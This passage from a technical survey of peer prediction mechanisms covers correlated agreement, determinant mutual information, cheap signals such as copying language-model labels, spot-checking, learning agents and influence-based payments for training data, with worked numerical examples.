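Kong and Schoenebeck show that the argument also holds for many other measures of how far the joint probabilities are from those of independent signals. One of these, based on total variation distance, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the delta matrix. Since the entries add up to zero, the positive ones make up half of this sum. Honest agents under correlated agreement therefore earn half of this measure, 0.04 for the airline and 0.30 for the scans. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes correlated agreement as this special case. The Bayesian truth serum also fits the framework, with Shannon's measure from the formula above.

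Measures in this family also affect how agents divide their effort. An annotator who studies only a fraction λ of the scans and guesses the rest earns at most λ times the full payment. If every scan takes the same effort, the annotator does best to study either all or none.

In practice, the center sees only a limited number of reports, not the probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck admit that their paradigm involves some "wishful thinking" here, and their theorem for multi-task rules assumes infinitely many tasks. With T tasks, the probability of any particular set of reports is a product of T joint probabilities, so the expected payment is a polynomial in those probabilities. Mutual information contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of tasks can give an exactly unbiased estimate of it, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*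 (2026) explains.

Putting the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information gives an estimate that is too high on average. Two agents who toss coins on 25 tasks will match slightly more or less often than expected, and either deviation counts as information. Their measured value averages about 0.02 nats, slightly more than the true value for two honest passengers. Correlated agreement avoids this problem if the center knows the signs, because its expected payment contains only products of two probabilities.

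### A measure that works with a few tasks

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduced *determinant mutual information*, a polynomial measure that still makes honesty a dominant strategy. It is the absolute value of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which for the airline is 0.83 × 0.03 − 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.02.

The proof uses the fact that the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. An agent's strategy is a matrix that gives the probability of each report after each signal. Using the strategy multiplies the determinant of the joint table by the determinant of this matrix, which has an absolute value of at most 1, and exactly 1 only if the agent reports honestly or relabels the signals. For the passenger who hides half of their bad flights, the strategy's determinant is 0.5, so the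 measure falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

With C possible answers, each term of the determinant is a product of C probabilities, so C tasks are enough to estimate it. But the determinant becomes negative if one agent swaps two labels, and taking the absolute value of an estimate would introduce a bias. Kong therefore pays for the square, using two separate estimates. The center divides at least 2C tasks into two groups, counts in each group how often the two agents gave each pair of answers, and pays

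$$\det(M_1)\times\det(M_2)$$

where M₁ and M₂ are the two tables of counts. The center doesn't need to know any probabilities or signs.

Suppose two travellers review the same four airlines, which are split into two groups of two. A group's determinant is 1 if the travellers agree on "good" for one airline and "bad" for the other. It is −1 if they disagree about both airlines and each gives one "good" and one "bad" review. Otherwise it is 0. For honest travellers, the determinant averages 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the average payment is 0.04² = 0.0016. Travellers who ignore their flights earn nothing on average.

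With so few tasks, the payment is almost always zero. Honest travellers earn 1 in about 0.26% of cases and −1 in about 0.10%. To compensate for $1 of effort per flight, the center would have to multiply the payments by 2,500, so each traveller would almost always receive nothing but occasionally win or lose $2,500. The theorem holds for agents who care only about their average payment, and few people would ignore such a risk. The minimum of 2C tasks is therefore enough for the incentive, but a sensible pay scheme needs more tasks to make the payment steadier.

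Paying by the determinant also differs from correlated agreement in how similar labels are handled. If annotators merge "suspicious" and "malignant", one row of the table is empty, its determinant is zero, and they earn nothing. Honest annotators earn a little (0.00013 on average with six scans), so they have a strict incentive to keep the labels apart. But if they cannot tell the two labels apart at all, the two rows are proportional, the determinant is again zero, and honest annotators earn nothing even if they are good at recognising benign scans. Kong's strict guarantees therefore require at least one peer for whom the determinant isn't zero.

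The payments can also rank agents by quality. If signals are independent given the truth, the determinant for two agents is the product of a factor for each agent's accuracy and a factor for how common the labels are. Kong shows that with at least three informative agents, agents whose reports have a larger determinant with the truth earn more on average, although the center never learns the truth.

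Squaring the determinant weakens the incentive for partial effort. With the three scan labels, an annotator who studies half of the scans and writes "benign" for the rest reduces the determinant to a quarter of its value, and so reduces the payment to a sixteenth. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) continues the search for polynomial measures. It introduces volume mutual information, which gives designers more choice, partly to improve incentives for effort.

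### Estimating the matrix from reports

Correlated agreement has a version for centers that don't know the signs. The center splits the tasks into two halves and uses the reports on each half to estimate the signs for scoring the other. Agents can gain little by trying to influence the estimated signs because, by the same argument as before, honest reporting scored with the correct signs pays at least as much as any strategies scored with any table of zeros and ones.

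The remaining risk is estimating a sign wrongly when everyone is honest. Each wrong sign reduces honest agents' expected payment by the size of the entry, so mistakes about entries close to zero matter little. Shnayder and colleagues prove that with n labels, a number of tasks proportional to n³ ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no strategies beat honesty by more than ε. Under this bound, halving ε takes four times as many tasks, and doubling the number of labels takes eight times as many.

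In the scan example, 100 shared scans would contain on average 8.75 that the first annotator labels "suspicious" and the second "malignant", against 6.25 expected by chance. Even if the center knew the chance level exactly, it would get the sign of the difference wrong about one time in five. If it gets the sign wrong for both entries for this pair of labels, it rewards only exact matches, and annotators who merge the labels earn 0.05 more than honest ones. Merging also lowers the risk of a wrong sign, because the entries of the merged matrix are all 0.15 or −0.15.

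### Agents and tasks that differ

Using one matrix for all agents assumes that every pair of agents has the same pattern of signs. Correlated agreement tolerates differences in accuracy, which change the sizes of the entries but not their signs. With two labels, the assumption holds if all agents are positively correlated with one another. With more labels, it can fail. For example, if a harsh grader gives a 2 to essays that others give a 4, a common matrix may treat these correlated reports as a mismatch. Agarwal and others (2017) addressed this by grouping agents who report similarly and using a separate matrix for each pair of groups, which makes the guarantee approximate.

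Correlated agreement can also stop being informed truthful when tasks differ. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives an example with three tasks in which it fails even though the center uses the correct signs for each bonus task. This happens because the penalty tasks no longer show how often the agents would match by chance on the bonus task. If nearly all scans from one hospital are benign but only half of those from another are, a penalty based on the second hospital's scans is too small for a bonus task from the first.

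An agent may also use different strategies on different tasks. For correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues show that if each agent sees the tasks in its own random order, varying the strategy from task to task is equivalent to using the average strategy throughout. This equivalence doesn't hold for the determinant, which isn't linear in the probabilities, so Kong has to assume that each agent uses one strategy for all tasks. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines Kong's rule without this assumption and lets agents choose all their reports together after seeing all their signals. Zhang and Schoenebeck had earlier designed *matching agreement* for such agents, aiming to keep honesty among the best-paid strategies.

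### What a center must know

In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) asked when any multi-task rule can make honesty strictly best. Their main result concerns rules that pay for each report separately, which include correlated agreement but not the determinant rule.

Under such a rule, the expected payment for each report is a linear function of the agent's beliefs about its peers. The beliefs for which a given report pays best therefore form a region with straight edges, and together these regions form a power diagram. With two possible answers there is one boundary, like the ticket price in the airline example.

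Zheng and colleagues prove that a suitable rule exists if and only if two conditions hold. First, for any frequencies of the peers' honest reports, a power diagram must separate the beliefs that follow from different signals. Second, the diagram's boundaries must depend on those frequencies in a way that the center can reproduce, on average, from the peers' reports on the other tasks.

A rule for a single task uses one fixed boundary between reporting "good" and "bad", so it fails for one of two passengers who reach the same belief of 0.3 after opposite experiences. With many tasks, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can set the boundary at the frequency of "bad". A passenger with a belief of 0.3 then reports "bad" if that frequency is 0.1 and "good" if it is 0.5.

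Zheng and colleagues give a necessary condition that applies to every rule, including the determinant rule. Given the joint probabilities of all honest reports, but with the labels removed from one agent's answers, the center must be able to restore the labels. It can do this if it knows that honest passengers agree more often than chance. If it considers it equally possible that they disagree more often than chance, it cannot restore the labels, and so no rule can make honesty strictly better than a swap by one agent.

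They also considered asking agents for something other than their signals, such as an expected star rating. Suppose two agents' signals are independent given the truth and the center is uncertain about the probabilities. Rules that pay for each report separately can then elicit such an average only if it reveals the agent's whole posterior about the truth. An expected rating usually doesn't, because many posteriors have the same average, so a site that wants only the average would have to ask for the whole posterior.

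## Cheap signals, noisy scores and agents that learn, 2016–2025

Annotators who label scans by file number earn 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.18 for honest work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this problem is common. A student can see an essay's length and grammatical errors without assessing its argument, and a diner can judge a restaurant by its decor without eating there. These are *cheap signals*, which agents can observe with little effort and use to make their reports agree without doing the work.

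A language model can supply a cheap signal for many labelling tasks. Suppose that a model always gives the same label for the same scan, calls half of the scans malignant and is right 70% of the time. Honest annotators are right 80% of the time, as before, and their errors are independent of the model's. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays:

| Strategies | Agreement on the same scan | Agreement on different scans | Payment |
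|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both copy the model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One copies, the other is honest | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Honesty is still an equilibrium if the effort of looking at a scan is worth less than 0.06, but the annotators earn almost three times as much if both copy the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because an annotator with an honest peer earns 0.24 by copying and 0.18 by looking.

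Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no rule can avoid this in every setting if it uses only the reports and no knowledge of the signals' probabilities. If a signal that takes no effort to observe has the same joint probabilities as the signal the center wants, the center receives the same reports with the same probabilities whichever signal agents report. It must therefore pay the same on average for both, so agents prefer to report the one that takes no effort. The theorem doesn't establish how common such settings are.

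### Checking some of the reports

A center can distinguish the two signals if it compares some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. For the unchecked reports, it could use peer prediction or pay a fixed sum. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown find that peer prediction can require more checks than the fixed sum, even though it uses more information.

Suppose that the center checks each scan with probability p, and that the pathologist who does the checking is always right. For a checked scan, the center uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with the pathologist in place of the peer. An honest annotator earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 per check on average, while one who labels by file number earns 0. If unchecked scans pay a fixed sum and looking takes effort worth 0.03, looking pays when

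$$0.30\,p>0.03$$

so the center has to check slightly more than 10% of scans. The calculation doesn't depend on what other annotators do, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

If the center instead uses peer prediction for the unchecked scans, annotators who label by file number earn 0.50 on each of them. Honesty by all pays more only if

$$0.30\,p+0.18\,(1-p)-0.03>0.50\,(1-p)$$

which requires checks on more than 56% of scans. The center could also check so often that labelling by file number stops being an equilibrium, but this takes even more checks, about 66%.

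The general theorem applies only if reporting the cheap signal would be an equilibrium that pays more than honesty even if effort cost nothing and the center made no checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that this condition holds for every suitable rule they know of, including PTS and correlated agreement, if the cheap signal is equally likely to take each value. Agents can produce such a signal by applying a fixed formula to a task's description. For rules that also collect beliefs, the result needs a symmetric scoring rule. Peer prediction rewards agents for following the group, so when the group reports the cheap signal, the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the cost of effort.

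This comparison is demanding because it requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. If annotators are likely to be honest as long as their peers are, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule already pays them 0.18 for looking, without any checks. The comparison also ignores the cost of the payments, because Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown have in mind grades and virtual points, which cost the center nothing. The simpler design does have some practical support. Wright and two colleagues had used it for peer grading in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

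Other comparisons have reached different conclusions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found at least three metrics in use for comparing peer prediction with spot checks, which sometimes gave contradictory results. They showed that two of the metrics are the same in certain contexts, and proposed a common metric that expresses a rule's effectiveness in terms of spot-checking.

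Checks become less effective as the cheap signal improves. If annotators can copy the model that is right 70% of the time, they earn 0.20 per check without looking at the scan, so even with fixed pay for unchecked scans, the center has to check 30% of scans instead of 10%. If the model is better than the annotators, no number of checks will make them look, but then the center may as well use the model. Using the model instead doesn't work when the center wants people's own opinions, such as which of two chatbot answers they prefer, and there may also be no correct answer to check those opinions against.

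### How many workers copy

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30% on a summarisation task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the share. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Workers who were asked not to use a model left out more of the essential keywords.

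These estimates are from 2023 and concern writing tasks, so they are weak evidence of how many workers copy today or on other tasks. Copying is also harder to detect when the worker only picks a label, because there is no prose style to analyse.

### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed one solution in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018). They assume that agents who work harder or know more also know what less informed agents believe. For example, a careful grader can guess what grade someone would give after checking only the grammar, but a careless grader cannot guess the careful one's grade. The center therefore lets graders report one or more low-effort evaluations alongside their own, so that it can separate out the information that took more effort and reward what it adds.

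The center may be able to observe the cheap signal itself. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have it ask a language model to label the same tasks, and then apply correlated agreement separately to the tasks that received each label. If the model's label for a scan is k, the annotator's report is x and a peer's report on the same scan is y, the annotator's score is

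$$T(x,y,k)-T(x,y',k)$$

where y′ is a peer's report on another scan that the model also labelled k. T is 1 if x and y occur together on scans labelled k more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. An annotator's final score is an average over many such pairs of scans.

If the annotators copy the center's labels exactly, they write k for every scan labelled k, so the bonus and penalty cancel and they score 0. Honest annotators still agree on the same scan with probability 0.68. About 70% of the scans that the model labels malignant are malignant, and an honest annotator writes "malignant" for 62% of the scans in this group. Two honest annotators therefore agree on two different scans from the group with probability 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53. Their score is 0.15, slightly below the original 0.18, because the center no longer pays for information it already has from the model's labels.

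In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model gives its usual label for a scan 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time, and its usual label is right 70% of the time. The center's sample may then differ from the usual label, so annotators who each ask the model separately still agree more than the center's labels explain. They score 0.12, while honest annotators score 0.16. An annotator who copies the model while the peer is honest scores 0.03.

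Zhang and colleagues prove two results that correspond to these cases:

- If the center's labels explain nearly all of the correlation between the workers' cheap signals, and between those signals and the truth, no strategy beats honesty by more than a small amount.
- If honest workers' reports are merely more strongly correlated with one another, given the center's labels, than copied reports are with honest or other copied reports, honesty beats every *naive strategy*. Workers who use a naive strategy answer honestly on some tasks and guess or copy on the rest.

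The second result doesn't cover workers who combine their own judgement with the model's, for example by reporting "toxic" if either they or the model considers a comment toxic. Zhang and colleagues show that this can earn workers more than honest reporting when the center's labels don't explain all of the correlation. They consider the strategy unrealistic for workers who want to save effort, but someone who does the work and uses a model for a second opinion might do much the same.

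Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The stricter condition failed, since samples from the same model remained correlated even after conditioning on a third sample. The weaker condition generally held when the center used the same model as the workers, but when it used a different one, much of the correlation often remained. If the center doesn't know which model the workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing a score with each candidate model and keeping the lowest score.

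To see whether the scores could identify cheaters, they replaced some of the real workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Up to 20% of workers were of each kind. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixtures:

| Data | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Estimated error rates | Conditioned score |
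|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The "estimated error rates" come from a standard statistical method that infers the true answers and each worker's accuracy together. Conditioning improved only slightly on ordinary correlated agreement in the first three datasets, but the gain was large on the preference data, especially for the most difficult mixtures. In the worst tenth of these, correlated agreement scored at most 0.43, worse than chance, while the conditioned score reached 0.77. The conditioned score usually beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the model labeled only half of the tasks.

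These tests measure detection but not incentives, since nobody was paid according to the scores. Some of the original workers may also have cheated, which would make every method look worse. The weaker condition depends on people agreeing with each other in ways that a model can't reproduce, and the five models are now several generations old, so it would need testing again with current ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models greatly outperform people, any remaining agreement between people may no longer reflect the truth, and the score could reward shared mistakes.

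### Fair on average, unfair to individuals

Even if nobody cheats, a score that is right on average can be wrong about individual workers. Suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule compares both with peers who are right 80% of the time. The first earns 0.24 per scan on average and the second 0.18, but each payment is −1, 0 or 1. If the payments are independent, the better annotator has earned less than the worse one about 35% of the time after 20 scans, and about 25% of the time after 100. If they were instead scored by how many of their labels matched pathology results, the better annotator would be behind only 13% of the time after 20 scans.

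*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) argues that payments should reliably measure the quality of each agent's reports, a property it calls *measurement integrity*. This matters most when the reward is a grade, because a student who deserves a B would not be satisfied with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F.

In simulated courses, 500 students each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. All of them graded honestly, but they differed in effort and generosity. The rule that ranked the graders best does not guarantee honesty. It penalises a grader by the squared distance between their grade and the submission's average grade. With enough assignments, its payments correlated almost perfectly with the graders' accuracy. Most peer prediction rules did worse than even output agreement.

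PTS was among the poor performers, probably because it pays so much for a rare match that one can outweigh many common ones. Burrell and Schoenebeck didn't test PTSC, which they describe as essentially a prototype of PTS, although PTS came first. PTSC uses the same scaling, so it might have the same weakness. The quiz experiment at EPFL didn't examine whether the more accurate students earned more.

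Without major changes, Kong's determinant rule would have paid everyone zero in this setting. The exceptions were two rules that mostly ranked graders better than output agreement did. Both pay graders according to information measures, one of them based on mutual information. These versions fitted a statistical model with a bias and a reliability for each grader, instead of counting how often pairs of grades occur together.

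Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the test with 10,857 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five rules ranked graders best: two that use squared distance, the two with fitted models, and output agreement.

The squared-distance rules were also easy to exploit. In the simulations, students improved their rank by moving each grade they gave halfway towards the usual average of 7. The version of mutual information that used a fitted model resisted every strategy tested, including giving everyone a 10 when most others did. PTS also resisted manipulation well on the real data, when one student at a time changed their grades. This suggests a trade-off between ranking people accurately and resisting manipulation, which a good statistical model can reduce. But the model must suit the task, and the center must be able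 to estimate it from few reports.

### Whether agents learn to be honest

Agents may never reach a truthful equilibrium even when one exists. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied two agents who label a long series of tasks and adjust their strategies as they go. On each task, an agent can report its signal honestly, report the opposite label, or give a fixed label regardless of its signal. Correlated agreement pays an agent when its report matches its peer's on the current task, and deducts from that payment when its report matches the peer's on the previous task.

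Researchers often assume that learners have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run an agent does about as well on average as it would have done with the best single option. Feng and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't guarantee truthful reporting. For any rule based on a fixed number of past tasks, two agents can agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals and still have no regret.

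They show that the agents eventually either both report honestly or both swap the labels if they choose by a fixed formula, based on what each option would have earned so far, that meets four conditions. The formula must treat all options alike, never favour an option that has earned less, and be almost certain to choose an option once its lead is large. The chance of choosing anything else must also shrink fast enough as the lead grows.

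This follows from how the payments work. An agent who always writes "malignant" gains 1 whenever the peer writes "malignant" and loses 1 on the next task, so its total stays between −1 and 1. Honesty and swapping earn opposite totals, so at least one of them is never far behind always writing "malignant". If one agent is mostly honest and the other mostly swaps, both lose money and start to change strategy. Once both happen to favour the same strategy, it earns more for both, so they choose it more often.

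Faltings summarises this as a result for a family of no-regret algorithms, but the family includes algorithms that can have regret, such as always choosing the option with the highest total so far. Feng and colleagues added the condition on how fast other choices must become rare after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the version published in 2022. Without that condition, the probability of choosing the shared strategy still approaches 1, but the proof doesn't show that the agents stop trying other strategies.

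The theorem also requires that there be two possible signals and that each way of agreeing be more likely than each way of disagreeing. The scan example meets this condition, since each way of agreeing has probability 0.34 and each way of disagreeing has probability 0.16. The airline example does not, because the probability that both passengers have a bad flight is 0.03, while the probability that only the first does is 0.07. Feng and colleagues also ran simulations, but they explain in their revised paper that the signals they used didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and that their measure of convergence also counted agents who settled on an uninformative answer.

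Agents in this model have no cheap signal and observe without effort, so the result doesn't show what learners would do if they could also copy a language model. In the scan example, copying pays 0.50 once both agents do it. Players in the Halloween experiment moved towards uninformative answers when these paid more than honesty, so there is little reason to expect learning alone to prevent copying.

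## Paying for training data by its effect on a model, 2018–2026

Many centers buy labels and measurements only to train a model on them. Such a center can judge a data point by what it does to the model. It trains the model once with the data point and once without it, then compares the two versions' losses (their average prediction errors) on separate *reference data*. The difference is the data point's *influence*:

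$$I(z)=L(\text{model trained without }z)-L(\text{model trained with }z)$$

A data point has positive influence if it improved the model. Statisticians have used influence since at least 1980. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) proposed using it to set payments for data used in linear regression. In *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning*, Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020) applied it to models that several parties train together. Richardson's EPFL thesis, *Extensions of Peer Prediction Incentive Mechanisms* (2024), worked out the theory in more detail.

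The center pays a constant c times the influence. If the reference data come from other agents, this is a form of peer prediction, because the payment depends on how much a report helps to predict what others report.

### The peer truth serum as a special case

The simplest model is a histogram. Suppose a travel site has N reviews of an airline, predicts the next review from the shares R, and measures its loss by the logarithmic rule. If an agent adds report r, the share R[r] becomes (N·R[r] + 1)/(N + 1), and any other share R[y] becomes N·R[y]/(N + 1). The influence on a peer's report y is the change in the logarithm of its predicted probability:

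$$I(r,y)=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{N\,R[r]+1}{(N+1)\,R[r]}\approx\dfrac1N\left(\dfrac1{R[r]}-1\right) & \text{if } r=y\\[10pt] \ln\dfrac{N}{N+1}\approx-\dfrac1N & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The approximations use ln(1 + t) ≈ t for small t. They equal the payments of the peer truth serum (PTS) with a scaling constant of 1/N, less 1/N per payment. For example, if 10 of 100 reviews are "bad", a match on "bad" has an influence of 0.085, and the approximation gives 0.090. For a mismatch, both values are −0.010 to three decimal places.

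Richardson derives the same payment with a Taylor expansion in the weight of the new report, δ = 1/(N + 1), and notes that it becomes PTS exactly if the center keeps δ constant as the record grows. He also shows that, with δ constant, the condition for strict honesty becomes the self-predicting condition.

The approximation is poor for short records. With ten reviews, one of them bad, a match on "bad" has an influence of 0.60, while the approximation gives 0.90. If the record contains no bad reviews, both are infinite.

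### When honesty pays

Richardson's proof makes three assumptions about the agent:

- It knows nothing about the data beyond the center's existing record.
- It forms its new belief by adding its own observation to that record.
- It expects genuine data to improve the model on average.

The agent then expects the reference data to follow its new belief. The model trained on the record plus the true observation fits this belief best, so no other report leads to a lower expected loss. Honesty is a dominant strategy if the center has trusted reference data and trains only on its own record and this one report.

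If the center also trains on everyone else's reports, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is guaranteed to be a passenger's best strategy only when the others are honest too. For example, if false reports have pushed the share of bad reviews above a passenger's own estimate, the passenger does best to write "good" even after a bad flight. PTS rewards the same "helpful" lie.

In the 2020 chapter, Richardson and colleagues make the stronger claim that whenever the reference data are honest, every participant's dominant strategy is either to be truthful or to drop out. Their proof assumes that participants know neither the distribution of the data nor the center's model, so anything they invent has an expected influence of zero. That assumption is hard to reconcile with federated learning, where the coordinator sends the current model to every participant. The thesis claims dominance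 only for the version that leaves out other agents' reports.

Agents may also have to supply the reference data. The center can then set aside a random share of reports as reference data, pay nothing for them, and scale up the other payments to compensate. Honesty remains an equilibrium because agents don't know which reports the center will set aside. Richardson also derives what share of the reference data can be false before lying pays more than honesty. If honest and false data are equally easy to model, the limit is half.

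### Budgets and duplicated data

The peer rules in earlier sections compare reports with one another, not with what the center already has. Richardson and colleagues note that if several participants submit the same data, the center has to pay each of them in full, so its costs have no limit. They raise the same objection to Liu and Wei's 2020 proposal, which applies correlated agreement to federated learning and lets participants earn money by replicating the existing model.

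With influence, the outcome depends on what the center compares each contribution with. Suppose two hospitals submit identical data, which reduce the loss by 0.10 the first time and by nothing the second time:

| How the center scores the data | First hospital | Second hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each against the original record | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| In order of arrival | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
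| Each against all other data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both orders of arrival | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With the payments in the first row, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, but the center pays twice for the same data. With those in the second row, the center scores each data point against the record so far. The individual reductions in loss then add up to the total reduction, so the center pays c times that total. For example, suppose a review site starts with one good and one bad review of an airline for which 10% of flights are bad. The site's expected loss starts at 0.693 and cannot fall below 0.325, so it pays at most 0.368c on average for all the reviews that follow, however many people write one.

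The budget can be large even when it is bounded. Losses typically fall in proportion to 1/n as the number of data points n grows, so the influence of each new point falls as 1/n². This encourages agents to submit data early, but the multiplier c must be high enough to compensate the last contributor, so earlier contributors get more than they need. By Richardson's inequality, if each data point takes effort worth e, a center that uses the same c throughout needs a budget above n(n − 1)e. For 100 data points that each take a dollar's worth of effort, the budget must exceed $9,900, or 99 times the total cost of the effort.

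Honest data can have very little influence, as the airline record shows. In the earlier example, a bad flight raised a passenger's probability for another from 0.1 to 0.3. With 100 reviews, honest reporting would then have an average influence of 0.0021. Under the assumptions of the influence proof, however, the probability rises only from 10/100 to 11/101, and the average influence is about 0.00005. To compensate for $1 of effort, the center would then have to multiply payments by about 21,000. A match on "bad" would pay about $1,800, and a mismatch would cost the passenger about $200.

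Retraining a large model to measure the influence of every data point is too slow, so the center has to approximate it. Richardson found that the first term of a standard approximation is useless for payments because its average over the training set is often zero. Adding the second term made the approximation about 12 times as accurate on average in tests with linear regression.

Processing the data in batches creates a different error. In his model of linear regression, with 500 initial points and a first batch of 100, the influences measured by removing each point in turn add up to 76% of the batch's real effect. They add up to 131% when each point is instead added separately to the initial 500. The center can correct this by rescaling the payments to match the measured improvement.

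### When the reference data are corrupted

The cases so far have used mostly honest reference data. Richardson also studies what happens when some of the data have false labels and the center doesn't know which. Let p be the share of accurate data in the training set and q the share in the reference set. With unlimited data and squared error as the loss, an accurate point has a higher expected influence than a corrupted one if and only if p < q.

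For example, suppose accurate sensors measure an average pollution level of 40 and corrupted ones report an average of 60. If 80% of the reference data are accurate, their average is 44. If 90% of the training data are accurate, the model predicts 42. Another report of 60 would move the prediction towards 44, so the center would pay for the false reading and charge for a true one. Influence payments therefore pull the training data towards the same mix of true and false reports as the reference data.

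With limited data, the center can sometimes do better than this. At p = q, accurate data still have more influence than corrupted data if the corrupted data produce more erratic models or, other things being equal, if most of the data are accurate. In tests on public regression datasets, the two groups had equal average influence close to p = q, as the theory predicts. The results for classification were less stable.

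Richardson also used influence to remove bad data. One method repeatedly deleted the point with the lowest influence and recomputed the influence of the rest. Another, which needed much less computation, kept each point with a probability that rose from 0 for the lowest influence to 1 for the highest. When 80% of the reference data were accurate, the two methods performed similarly and reduced the loss on accurate data by up to 40%. Once the training data were cleaner than the reference data, filtering made the model worse.

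### Reports that are real numbers

Even when their owners report honestly, two sensors almost never give the same pollution level to many decimal places, so PTS cannot pay for exact matches. The center could sort the readings into bins, but wide bins give owners no reason to be precise within a bin, and narrow bins make matches rare and payments erratic.

The *continuous truth serum* in Richardson's thesis avoids fixed bins. It converts the agent's reading and the peer's into their percentiles in the public distribution R, written as q and q′ between 0 and 1. If a bin contains a share b of R, PTS would pay 1/b for a match. Now suppose the center shifts the bins by a random amount. Two readings then fall into the same bin with probability 1 − |q − q′|/b, or never if they are more than b apart. Multiplying the two gives the average payment:

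$$T(q,q')=\max\left(0,\ \frac{b-|q-q'|}{b^2}\right)$$

Plotted against q′, the payment is a tent with its peak at q. If b is 0.2 and the agent's reading is at the 70th percentile, the agent receives 3.75 when the peer's reading is at the 75th percentile and nothing when it is at the 95th. An agent who knows only R expects a payment of 1 for any report, once the center has corrected for tents that extend below 0 or above 1. With categories instead of numbers and a small enough b, the rule reproduces PTS. It also keeps payments finite when an agent gives an answer that isn't yet in the record.

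The proof that honest reporting earns the most assumes that an agent's prior is R and that a reading raises the agent's belief only in values close to it, within a band that holds a share b of R, and by equal amounts above and below. Some ordinary beliefs don't meet these assumptions. Suppose two sensors' readings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and one owner's reading is one standard deviation above average. With a very narrow tent, the owner would do best to exaggerate, by reporting the value whose probability has grown by the largest factor. That value is 1/0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2 standard deviations above average.

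Richardson tested the rule in simulations with agents that changed their beliefs in the way the proof requires. These agents expected the highest payments when they reported honestly. Payments varied about as much as with fixed bins, and wider tents made payments steadier but smaller. The simulations didn't examine how real sensor owners change their beliefs.

### Scoring a whole dataset

A hospital usually has thousands of records to offer, so a center may prefer to score the dataset as a whole. One way is to treat it as a forecast of other people's data. The center computes how probable the peer's dataset D₂ is before and after seeing the agent's dataset D₁, and pays the logarithm of the ratio:

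$$\ln\frac{p(D_2\mid D_1)}{p(D_2)}=\ln\int\frac{p(\theta\mid D_1)\,p(\theta\mid D_2)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

This is their *pointwise mutual information*, whose average is the ordinary mutual information. The right-hand side holds if the two datasets are independent given the model's parameters θ. The center then needs only its prior for θ and its posterior given each dataset.

If each dataset is a single bad flight, θ is either "in trouble" or "sound", and one such flight changes their probabilities from 1/9 and 8/9 to 5/9 and 4/9, as before. The integral becomes (5/9)²/(1/9) + (4/9)²/(8/9) = 3, so the payment is ln 3. The direct calculation gives the same result, since 0.3/0.1 = 3.

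The rule applies the peer prediction method of Miller and colleagues to datasets instead of signals and subtracts a term that depends only on the peer's data, so it rewards honesty for the same reason as the original method. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to a method by Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) for two agents who predict a hidden label. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) adapted that method to datasets.

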